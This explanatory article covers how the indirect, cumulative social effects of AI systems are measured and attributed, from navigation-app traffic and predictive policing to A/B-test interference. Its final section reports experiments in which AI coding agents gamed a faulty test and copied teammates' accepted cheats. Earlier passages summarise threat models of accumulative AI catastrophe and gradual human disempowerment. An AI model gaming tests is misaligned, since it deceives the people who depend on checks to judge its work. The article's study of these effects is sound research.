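# Measuring and attributing the indirect social effects of AI systems that build up over time

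## What is an indirect externality that builds up over time?

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. The economist Arthur Pigou introduced the idea in 1920, using road traffic as one example. AI systems also produce externalities. Recommender systems (software that chooses and orders what each user sees), chatbots and route planners all affect people who never chose to use them. Many of these effects are indirect, reaching people through other people, markets or institutions, and they build up over years from contributions too small to notice individually. Economists, computer scientists and lawyers have tried to measure such effects and work out how much a particular system or company caused.

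A navigation app is a good first example because cars are easy to count. When a motorway jams, the app offers each driver a quicker route on city roads, and drivers who accept save a few minutes. The detour slows down as more drivers take it, and the app keeps sending people there until it takes as long as the motorway. Game theorists call this state a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver can gain by switching routes alone, though all of them together might do better if they were divided between the routes differently.

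In *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, Cabannes (2022) looked for this pattern on the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles, comparing the eastbound freeway with four parallel routes that Google Maps routinely suggested. On 10 March 2014, the freeway began to slow at 3:30 p.m., and between 4 and 5 p.m. all five routes took almost the same time. From 2013 to 2017, the evening flow of traffic leaving the freeway at the Baldwin Avenue exit tripled. Between 2014 and 2015, rush-hour trips on the parallel routes became about 20% slower, or roughly five minutes longer, while the freeway trip stayed at around 15 minutes. The freeway may not have become faster because new drivers filled the space that the detouring ones left, or because too few drivers left to make a difference.

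*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists harms other than lost time: noise, pollution, danger outside schools, and wear on roads not built for through traffic, which residents and local authorities then pay to repair. In *Traffic jam by GPS* (2024), Schade, Savino and colleagues collected 90 news stories about problems caused by navigation technology, 59 of which described traffic moving onto residential routes or shortcuts.

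The harm to the residents is an externality because they took no part in the exchange between the driver and the app. It is also indirect, diffuse and cumulative. These properties often occur together, but any one can occur without the others.

| Property | Meaning | A case with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | Falls on people outside the transaction, and the price does not reflect it | A car's brakes fail and it hits a pedestrian |
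| Indirect | Reaches people through other people, markets or institutions, not through their own contact with the system | A haulage firm buys better routing and passes the saving to its one large customer in a lower price |
| Diffuse | Spreads so thinly that each person's share is small | The app fails for an hour and a million users each arrive three minutes late |
| Cumulative | Grows as small contributions add up or reinforce one another | A driver who follows the app every day slowly forgets how to find the way without it |

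The brake failure example comes from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which cites a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders, because a company does not bear the full cost of that harm. The other properties make an effect hard to measure. An indirect effect may not appear in the app's usage logs, since the person it reaches may not have the app. A diffuse effect is hard to tell from ordinary day-to-day variation, and a two-week test will usually end before a cumulative effect has grown large enough to detect.

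### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha's legal analysis, *Beyond the individual* (2021), defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm by whose interest is set back. Her example is a biased facial recognition system. A person of colour who suffers discrimination because of the system suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of these individual harms across everyone the system wrongs in the same way. Societal harm is a setback to a different interest, that of living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which people hold whatever their colour and whether or not the system ever scans them.

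Smuha treats this as a kind of harm in its own right. A sceptic could answer that it harms just one more individual interest, shared by many more people, and not a separate interest of society. The dispute matters less for measurement than it seems to, because on either view a count of the people the system wronged will leave this harm out.

By these definitions, the side-street traffic is mostly collective harm. It is the sum of each household's lost minutes and broken sleep, and it would still be collective harm if it reached many more people. Arguably, part of the harm is also societal. Cabannes notes that before the apps, drivers followed direction signs, which were determined by city traffic plans. A town that can no longer decide which of its streets carry through traffic has lost something its residents held in common.

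Smuha also gives three reasons why the people affected seldom complain:

- **The knowledge gap problem.** People often do not know that a system has affected them, because its workings and its use are opaque. Those who suspect it struggle to prove the causal link.
- **The threshold problem.** Someone may know about the harm and still find it too small to justify the cost of a challenge.
- **The egocentrism problem.** A user may agree to the practice in return for some personal gain, which also weakens the position of anyone who wants to object on that user's behalf.

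The driver on the shortcut fits the last description well, since the app has just saved that driver several minutes. The residents fit less well, because many of them did complain. In Leonia, New Jersey, a town of 9,200 people, the mayor reported that traffic on Fort Lee Road had risen from 4,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day between 2014 and 2017, and in January 2018 the town closed 60 streets to through traffic at rush hour. Residents could complain because they saw the queues outside their homes and because the harm, though spread over many streets, was heavy on a few. If a recommender system made their neighbours trust elections less, they would have no such direct way to see it. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that no harm exists, which is part of why Smuha turns to environmental law for remedies that need no individual victim. Complaints are also a poor guide to the size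 of the overall effect. Schade and colleagues searched for stories about trouble, so their 90 articles provide no evidence about streets that became quieter.

### Incidents and slow changes

One of those articles, from the *Kent Messenger* in 2022, was about a lorry that followed its navigation system through the English village of East Farleigh and got stuck on the railway tracks. This is an incident because it happened to a particular driver on a particular day, and a newspaper reported it.

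Most systems for tracking AI harm collect events of this sort. The AI Incident Database publishes a definition of AI harm from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which has four elements: an entity that experienced the harm, a harm event or harm issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. A case that lacks any of these does not count as AI harm. The OECD's draft definition of an AI incident, which techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024) summarises, allows for indirect harm, but it too begins with an event.

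A delay that grew to five minutes over a year on a road beside the I-210 does not fit easily into CSET's framework. The change has no single date. It affected everyone who used the road, but most of them would have put the delay down to traffic, and the only record is in sensor data that Cabannes had to analyse. The requirement of a direct link is more of an obstacle than the abstractness of the harm, since CSET has a category for intangible harm, meaning harm that nobody can observe directly or that has no material effect.

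Smuha expects societal harm to build up slowly. It tends to appear well after the system comes into use, and it usually grows out of a widespread or repeated practice to which so many organisations contribute that no single one need feel responsible. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 academic documents and similarly finds that systemic risks from AI are described as rarely having a single source and as more often cumulative than sudden. The review records how scholars describe these risks without judging how plausible the descriptions are, so it is more evidence about the literature than about the risks themselves. If the description is roughly right, considerable slow change could occur in a year with few reported incidents.

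### Counterfactual, attribution and audit

Saying that the app slowed the side roads means comparing them with the same roads in a world without the app, which is called the counterfactual. Evaluation textbooks such as the one hosted by BCcampus treat an effect as the difference between the two. They point out that nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, because the same street cannot both have the app and not have it, and researchers therefore have to construct a substitute.

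A toy network in Cabannes's dissertation shows how much the stand-in matters. A hundred cars travel from A to D through B, through C, or through B and then C over a short connecting link. The roads A–B and C–D each take 1 + x/100 units of time, where x is the number of cars on the road. The roads A–C and B–D always take 2 units, and the link takes 0.25. If everyone uses the app, half the cars take the link, the rest split evenly between the other two routes, and every trip takes 3.75 units.

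Whether the app helps or harms drivers depends on what they would do without it. If they would know only the route over the link, all hundred would use it and each trip would take 4.25 units, so the app makes everyone faster. If they would not know about the link, they would split evenly between the two outer routes and each trip would take 3.5 units, so the app makes everyone slower. The roads, the app and the final traffic are the same in both cases.

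Something similar probably explains a disagreement about real cities. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2026) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome while raising the share of drivers who follow an app from zero to 100%. Traffic moved towards the main roads, contrary to the claim that apps push it onto side streets. In Florence, the share of carbon dioxide emissions on motorways and major arteries rose from about 18% to 36%. But the simulated drivers without an app take roughly the fastest route with some random error, which scatters them over minor roads, while in Cabannes's account they stay on the freeway. An app that gives everyone similar advice will concentrate drivers who would otherwise be scattered, but it will move some drivers off the main road if they would otherwise all be stuck on it.

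The next step is attribution, which means working out how much of an observed change a given system or company caused. The glossary in the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* pairs it with the "alternative explanation", a plausible cause other than the one under study. On the I-210, the alternative explanation is that more people were driving. Cabannes thinks growing demand alone is unlikely to have tripled the flow at Baldwin Avenue, but could not say how much of the rise the apps caused. Road sensors count cars without recording where they came from or where they are going. Only the trajectories of individual vehicles would settle that, and the app companies hold those. Fremont, another Californian city with the same complaint, has an obvious alternative explanation, since nearby Silicon Valley added 152,000 jobs and only 28,000 homes between 2014 and 2018.

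Finally, a post-hoc audit examines a system after its release against stated criteria. An auditor might check whether a navigation app predicts arrival times accurately, respects turn bans and serves rich and poor districts equally well, and the app could pass every check while Fort Lee Road filled with traffic. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) argues more generally that, because a specification describes what passes between a machine and its surroundings, a system can meet both its specification and a fairness test while harming people with whom it exchanges nothing. Its example is Airbnb, which might treat all its guests and hosts fairly and still push up rents for the neighbours.

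### When a change counts as a harm

An indirect externality can also benefit outsiders. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulates traffic and air pollution in the village of Schattdorf, where rerouting some of the vehicles largely eliminated a nitrogen dioxide hotspot on the streets around the houses. The residents in the model got cleaner air from other people's route choices without paying for it. This result comes from a single run, in a village with several parallel roads. In the Italian simulations, with heavy traffic and every driver following the app, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut Milan's carbon dioxide emissions by 19–22%. In Rome, heavy use of Bing Maps raised emissions by as much as 9%. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in benefits to outsiders for the same reason that they underinvest in preventing harm to them.

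A measured change counts as a harm only when judged against a standard. Cabannes compares the 14,000 vehicles a day on Fort Lee Road with a standard under which a street of that class should carry fewer than 6,300. If the standard were total travel time across the region, the same traffic might count as an improvement, and if it were equal exposure to exhaust fumes, the answer would depend on who lives beside the freeway. In Smuha's definition, the word "wrongful" sets the standard, and people will interpret it differently. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its summary of the CSET framework, acknowledges that organisations that track incidents will probably disagree about what is harmful.

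A serious objection is that "societal harm" is too vague to measure. Unlike an oil spill, the erosion of the rule of law has no area or volume, and a critic can fairly suspect that people will apply such a loose term to whatever they already dislike. Smuha accepts that good metrics are hard to find, but she replies that even abstract interests have concrete parts. She points to the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index, which scores countries on such parts.

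This means that each claim has to specify an outcome, a population and a period. "Facial recognition erodes equality" specifies none of these. A version that does, and that could turn out to be false, is "In the five years after the police adopted facial recognition, the share of the city's adults who believe that officers treat all races alike fell further than it otherwise would have." Restating a claim this way does leave something out, because an index covers only what its makers could count, and an interest may decay in a part that nobody scored. The I-210 figures meet the requirement, since they give rush-hour travel time on four named routes from January to June of 2014 and of 2015. They show that the roads got slower, but not how many of the five minutes the apps account for.

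## How do small effects of an algorithm add up?

How large a slow effect becomes depends on how much an algorithm adds each year and on how quickly the earlier additions fade. A simple stock model, much like the arithmetic of a leaking tank, covers both:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + e

S(t) is the size of the effect after t years, e is the yearly contribution, and d is the share of the existing effect that fades each year. The effect starts at zero, so after one year it equals e. It levels off at S = e/d, where the amount that fades each year equals the amount added.

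Suppose a news feed lowers its users' trust in elections by half a point a year on a 100-point scale. If people recover half of any lost trust each year, the total loss levels off at 1 point, and a study of the first year measures half of it. If they recover only 5% a year, the loss levels off at 10 points, and the same study measures one twentieth of it.

| Years of exposure | Points lost if 50% fades each year | Points lost if 5% fades each year |
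|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Eventually | 1.0 | 10.0 |

The two columns start with the same number, so even a precise first-year result can't distinguish them. After two years the losses would be 0.75 and 0.98 points, a gap that would still be hard to detect with an ordinary survey. Predicting the eventual size of the loss requires an estimate of d, and one way to get it is to stop the exposure and measure how fast the effect disappears. If d is 5% a year, half of the loss would remain 13 years after the feed shut down. The same arithmetic applies to benefits, such as a skill that a tutoring program improves a little each year.

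The model keeps e and d fixed and assumes that each user's or company's contribution doesn't depend on what the others do. If any of these assumptions fails, effects can do more than add up.

### Feedback

The yearly contribution may grow as the accumulated effect grows. If 5% of the accumulated effect fades each year but it also generates new effects worth 4% of its size, the net loss is only 1% a year, and the effect eventually levels off at 100e instead of 20e. If it generates more than 5%, the effect grows without limit in this model. The first-year effect is e in every case.

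Predictive policing is the best-studied example. The software uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol, and the patrols then produce new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. A town has one officer and two areas, A and B. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in A, and black balls for recorded crimes in B. Each morning the software draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour. The model assumes that the officer finds crime at each area's true rate, which favours the police.

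If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random level rather than reliably approaching 50%. That level depends on the starting records and the luck of the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

If a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, the officer eventually goes only to B. When patrols are split evenly, the next record comes from A with probability 10/21, or 47.6%, so A's share of patrols tends to fall slightly below half. It tends to fall from every other split too, until it reaches zero.

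This shift can take a very long time. With rates this close, the number of records would have to grow more than ten-billion-fold before A's share of patrols fell from a half to a tenth. Larger differences speed up the process. So does discarding old records, because the initial records then no longer keep the split near where it began. Ensign and colleagues tested a more realistic case with data from the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first district should get 56.7% of the patrols. In an urn where each record had a 1% chance of expiring each day, the first district was getting nearly all of the patrols within 1,000 simulated days.

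The extreme result also requires patrols to be the only source of records. Suppose residents of the 10% and 11% areas report crimes at the true rates, and the software gives those reports half the weight. Under the paper's formula, about 54% of patrols would then go to B, which has 52% of the crime. That error is small enough for a city to tolerate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is patchier. When they simulated PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used, its allocations swung widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level.

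They also found a remedy that doesn't require changing the software. If officers go to an area 90% of the time, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover there before updating the records. This cancels the effect of extra patrols on an area's recorded crime, and in the simulations the allocation of patrols then moved to roughly the correct split. Without a correction like this, the loop biases the data that an evaluator would use to check the software. The records will show more crime where the software predicted it because officers were sent there.

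### Sameness

The sum can also go wrong when many organisations rely on one system, a situation known as algorithmic monoculture. The usual worry is that a single flaw would affect them all at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can cause a loss even when nothing breaks and the shared algorithm is better than what it replaced.

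In the model, firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can get its list from its own human evaluator or from a vendor that sells the same algorithmic ranking to everyone. A simple version has two firms and one outstanding candidate, who is worth 1 to either firm, and everyone else is worth 0. A human evaluator puts the outstanding candidate at the top of the list 60% of the time and at the bottom otherwise, and the two firms' evaluators make their mistakes independently. The algorithm puts the outstanding candidate at the top 80% of the time, but firms that share it also share its mistakes. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

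| | Rival uses a human evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human evaluator | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.56 | 0.40 |

A firm is better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it and each ends up with 0.40. Each would have had 0.42 if both had kept their evaluators. When the two evaluators are independent, the second firm can hire a candidate the first overlooked, and one of the firms hires the outstanding candidate 84% of the time. With a shared ranking, the second firm has no separate evaluation to catch what the first missed, and the figure is 80%.

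A trial at one firm would get the sign of the overall effect wrong. It would show the value of that firm's hires rising from 0.42 to 0.56, but miss the rival's fall to 0.36 and the loss to both firms once the rival adopted the algorithm too.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for human evaluators of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will produce this trap if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm that picks second does better when the firm that picked first used a less accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer, as the connecting link did in Cabannes's toy network.

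The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another example the total falls by about 4%. Sharing an algorithm doesn't always cause a loss. In the two-firm case above, an algorithm that was right more than 84% of the time would leave both firms better off. Sharing makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors, and it can help under some others.

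Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm selfishly chooses its source of advice, the total value of the hires is still at least half of the best achievable total, for any number of firms and rankings. The proof requires that no hire has negative value and, roughly, that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can violate the second condition without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. Kleinberg and colleagues call the bound reassuring, and it does rule out a collapse, but it still allows a loss of up to half the achievable value. The total also counts only what employers gain, so it leaves out the harm to an applicant whom the shared ranking undervalues and every firm then turns down.

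This work on hiring is all theoretical and doesn't measure the size of the effect in real labour markets. For AI-assisted writing, experimenters have directly measured how similar the texts are.

### Thresholds and lock-in

In the stock model, an effect fades once its cause stops, but a large effect may not fade if it weakens whatever was making it fade. Suppose half of the effect fades each year while S is at or below 3, but only 5% when S is above 3. If the algorithm adds 1 a year, S levels off at 2. If it adds 1.6, S seems to be levelling off just above 3 for the first few years, but it crosses the threshold in the fifth and then climbs towards 32.

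If the yearly contribution is cut back to 1, S now settles at 20 instead of returning to its old level of 2. The contribution would have to fall below 0.15 for S to drop under the threshold again, and even if it stopped altogether, S would take more than 40 years to fall that far from 32. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. A researcher who stopped collecting data after four years would have results that fit a harmless effect of about 3.

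*Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) simulates political polarization as a feedback loop between group identity and social contact. When people can more easily find others like themselves, their identities strengthen, and they then seek out similar people even more. The model has two stable states, a "fluid" one with weak identities and mixed contacts and a "solid" one with strong identities and uniform groups, and it switches between them abruptly. AISSR (2021), the social science institute at the University of Amsterdam, reported that the model also shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its history as well as on current conditions.

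RPI's *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization* describes a different model, with politicians in place of social media users. Researchers varied the legislators' intolerance, party identity and extremism, and the strength of an outside threat. Past a certain point, polarization kept climbing. Reducing the causes reversed it in some cases, but in others it was irreversible.

These results show that lock-in can follow from plausible assumptions about how people behave. They do not establish whether any actual country has such a threshold, or where it lies. Some experimenters have switched off real feeds to check whether their effects persist.

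### Simulating what nobody can wait for

A researcher who suspects that an effect will take twenty years to develop can simulate the system instead of waiting. The researcher can also run the same simulated society with and without the algorithm and compare the results. The traditional tool is the agent-based model, in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules and the researcher studies the pattern that results. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly replaced the rules with language models, which can read a post and write a reply.

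Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small social network of this kind with 500 agents. Each had a persona based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Over 10,000 steps, the agents wrote posts about news stories, reposted one another and chose whom to follow. Three familiar problems appeared:

- Only about 8% of the follower links between Democrats and Republicans or within either party crossed party lines.
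- The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts.
- More partisan users had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems may come mainly from the basic design of social media, in which reposting determines who becomes visible, rather than from ranking algorithms. If so, it would be wrong to attribute all the polarization on a platform to its algorithm. However, their base model still imitated algorithmic amplification by filling half of each agent's timeline with popular posts from people the agent did not follow.

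The version that showed those posts in chronological order is the better test. Attention became much more equal, with the Gini coefficient for followers (0 means perfect equality, and 1 means one user has all the followers) falling from 0.83 to 0.51. The party divide did not shrink, and the advantage of partisan users grew. In this simulation, then, ranking by popularity accounts for much of the inequality but little of the party divide.

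The other five changes had smaller effects, although Larooij and Törnberg made them more extreme than any company would. Promoting posts that scored well on empathy and reasoning raised the share of cross-party links to about 13% but concentrated attention on fewer users. Showing people more posts from the other party had almost no effect.

A later experiment in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) casts doubt on the segregation result. It used the same simulation framework and changed only the personas. The original personas included lines such as "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of public figures and groups that the agent loved or hated. With these personas, almost no cross-party links formed. The experiment then removed the statement of party and the love and hate lists, but kept the agents' ideology, demographics and views on which issues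 mattered. Cross-party links became far more common, closer to the 21.5% found among US legislators on Twitter.

The personas were already too partisan before they interacted. The gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other was about 15 points wider than among the survey respondents they were modelled on. Michailidis and colleagues suggest this is because a survey records an opinion on every question, even those the respondent hardly cares about, and a language model treats each answer as an instruction.

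No version of the personas matched all the real data. Removing the love and hate lists made the agents' feelings match the survey but did not change whom they followed. Democratic agents reached the legislators' rate of cross-party links only when the line about how they had voted was also removed, and their feelings were then milder than those of real respondents. The Twitter figures are also an imperfect standard, because they come from politicians and people who follow politicians.

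The method is generally weak on validation, which means checking that a model represents reality well enough for its purpose. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), also by Larooij and Törnberg, reviews 35 such simulations and argues that language models make this old problem worse. Nobody can trace why a language model gave a particular answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers. The models tend to exaggerate stereotypes, and they sometimes generate memories that contradict an agent's history. Their training data may also describe the events or networks that the researcher wants to reproduce. A simulated echo chamber, for example, is weaker evidence if the language model was trained on thousands of articles about echo chambers.

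*Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a simulation from a system's design. The paper uses the term "visibility allocation system" for any automated or partly automated system that selects what information to show a person, such as a search engine, a recommender system or a tool that screens job applicants. A researcher first draws the system as a diagram of processes, stored data and the people involved, with arrows for the flow of data. Any closed circle of arrows is a potential feedback loop. Programming each process turns the diagram into a simulation, which the researcher can use to compare the long-run results of different designs.

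One example is a tool that helps families choose a high school by predicting how well a pupil would do at each one. The predictions are based on past results and influence families' choices, which determine who attends each school and so affect the next set of results. A school that wanted to avoid struggling pupils could give little help to the ones it had. The tool would then predict poor results there for similar children and stop recommending the school to them. Researchers proposed such a tool in 2009, but nobody pointed out this loop for about 15 years, although it is obvious in a diagram of the system.

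Whether schools would behave this way is unknown, and Ionescu and colleagues leave that question to surveys and experiments. The diagram can show that a loop exists, but the loop's strength depends on what the programmer assumes about schools and parents. The same is true of the urn and the simulated social network. Simulations can show that a mechanism could produce an effect and which assumptions the result depends on, but estimating the effect's size requires assumptions based on data.

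### How far could accumulation go?

Some authors think that accumulated effects could end in catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. In discussions of AI, people usually imagine it as a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many smaller harms weaken the institutions that would normally repair damage, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but have a large combined effect.

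The paper illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. By then, fake content has polluted public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe official information do not cooperate with the response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. In the stock model, d shrinks for years before the blackout shows how little is left.

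One objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread fast, but weak evidence that they are irreversible, since most of what it disrupted recovered. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh answers that a simpler model would be misleading because the complexity is real, and calls for monitoring and for simulations tested against data. Until those exist, there is no estimate of where the hypothesised thresholds are or how near they might be.

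*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose the ability to influence what happens to them, even without a shock. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. That reason weakens if AI does most of the work and the taxes come from AI companies' profits. Firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that do not, and the winners can spend their money on shaping laws and public opinion. In the worst case, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

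In the milder version, people remain comfortable and output grows quickly, but they make a shrinking share of economic decisions. Most standard indicators would look healthy, so anyone relying on them would miss this change.

New technology has usually raised living standards in the end, and people organise against harms they can see, as Leonia did when it closed its streets to through traffic. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies may not adapt to AI in the same way. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move into others, so employers and governments still needed them. AI could replace people in nearly all cognitive work, which would remove the pressure that made past adaptation happen. They add that noticing the harm and coordinating against it might not be enough, because the usual remedies depend on one another. Voters might use the state to protect their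 economic position, but companies with growing economic power would be influencing the state at the same time.

The disagreement is largely about whether a society's ability to correct a problem rises or falls as the problem grows. In Leonia it rose, because heavier traffic angered more residents and they still controlled the town council. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fall, because the harm they describe is the loss of such control. Their argument gives a reason history may be a poor guide, but it does not show that the ability to respond has begun to decline. Part of the argument could be tested now, for instance by checking whether governments that depend less on their citizens' work and taxes also respond less to what they want.

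## Why can a sound experiment miss the effect on society?

Real data on the size of an effect often come from a randomised experiment, which technology companies call an A/B test. A company gives a new version of its system to a random group of users, leaves the others on the old version and compares the two groups' average outcomes. Because users are assigned at random, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and the users on the old version can stand in for the counterfactual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, cites counts of more than 25,000 tests a year at Booking.com and about 100,000 at Microsoft.

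The method relies on the easily overlooked assumption that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment and not on who else gets it, as Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. A blood pressure pill meets this condition because one patient's pill does nothing to another patient's arteries, but a vaccine violates it because it also protects unvaccinated neighbours. Statisticians call this effect on other people interference, or spillover.

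### When the control group changes too

Suppose an AI writing tool makes it easy to produce fluent messages, and people trust online messages less as more of the senders use it. A survey scores each person's trust from 0 to 100, and the score follows a simple formula:

Y = a + bD + cp

Here a is the score in a world without the tool, D is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and p is the share of other people who use it. The effect of a person's own use is b, and the effect of everyone else's use is c. Let a = 60, b = −0.2 and c = −12.

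| Share of people using the tool | Non-user's trust | User's trust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 | – | – |
| 1% | 59.9 | 59.7 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 54.0 | 53.8 | −0.2 |
| 100% | – | 47.8 | – |

A perfectly run experiment measures only the gap between the two groups, b, which is 0.2 points, so the tool would appear to do almost no harm. But full adoption lowers trust from 60 to 47.8, a loss of 12.2 points, which is b + c. The other 12 points, c, affect both groups equally, so they cancel when the experimenter subtracts one group's average from the other's. A bigger sample would only make the estimate of b more precise.

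The two effects can also have opposite signs. If a tool that polishes job applications raises a user's chance of an interview by 5 percentage points, and the number of interviews is fixed, the extra interviews come from other applicants. Then c is −5, and b + c is zero. An experiment would show a real benefit to each user, but that benefit would disappear once everybody had the tool. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) calls this a competitive spillover, and distinguishes it from a social spillover, in which people influence others they are connected to.

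An experiment on a recommender system can also miss part of an effect because the treatment and control groups usually supply training data to the same system. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes how each group's behaviour then affects what the other group sees. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted videos of celebrities urging viewers to sleep. The platform showed them to a random group of users between 1 and 5 a.m. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues explain that the reminders showed that these users liked celebrity videos, and the recommender kept supplying them. If the recommender also used this information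 to change the control group's feeds, the comparison understates the effect.

Experiments can miss benefits in the same way. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a new thumbnail design at the gaming platform Roblox. Tests before each of two launches showed no significant effect, but analyses afterwards showed an improvement both times. Creators may have redrawn their images to suit the new format. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other changes on the platform might explain some of the improvement.

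They recommend raising the treated share in stages, including a stage at 50%, and checking whether the measured effect grows. This works if other people's use affects users and non-users differently. In the writing-tool example, the measured effect would not grow, because the gap between users and non-users is 0.2 points at every level of adoption.

### AI agents that copy a teammate's cheating

AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, now often work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads among them. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if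 they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled the code as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

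These agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat, and some problems may have been easier to cheat on. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid controlled what the record contained. With one accepted cheat in the record, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna. The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna is probably due to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, since 30 of 68 lone agents that read this sentence cheated with no example to copy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

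Testing agents one at a time is like running the writing-tool experiment with p at zero. A model that usually cheats after a teammate has got away with cheating would pass. Comparing two models within the same team could also mislead, because if one started cheating and the other copied it, the gap between them would shrink while the team as a whole got worse.

Catching the cheat did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, but that even a rejected one shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was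 already labelled as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show that cheating can spread between agents, but not how common this is in companies that use agent teams.

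### Slow, small and uneven effects

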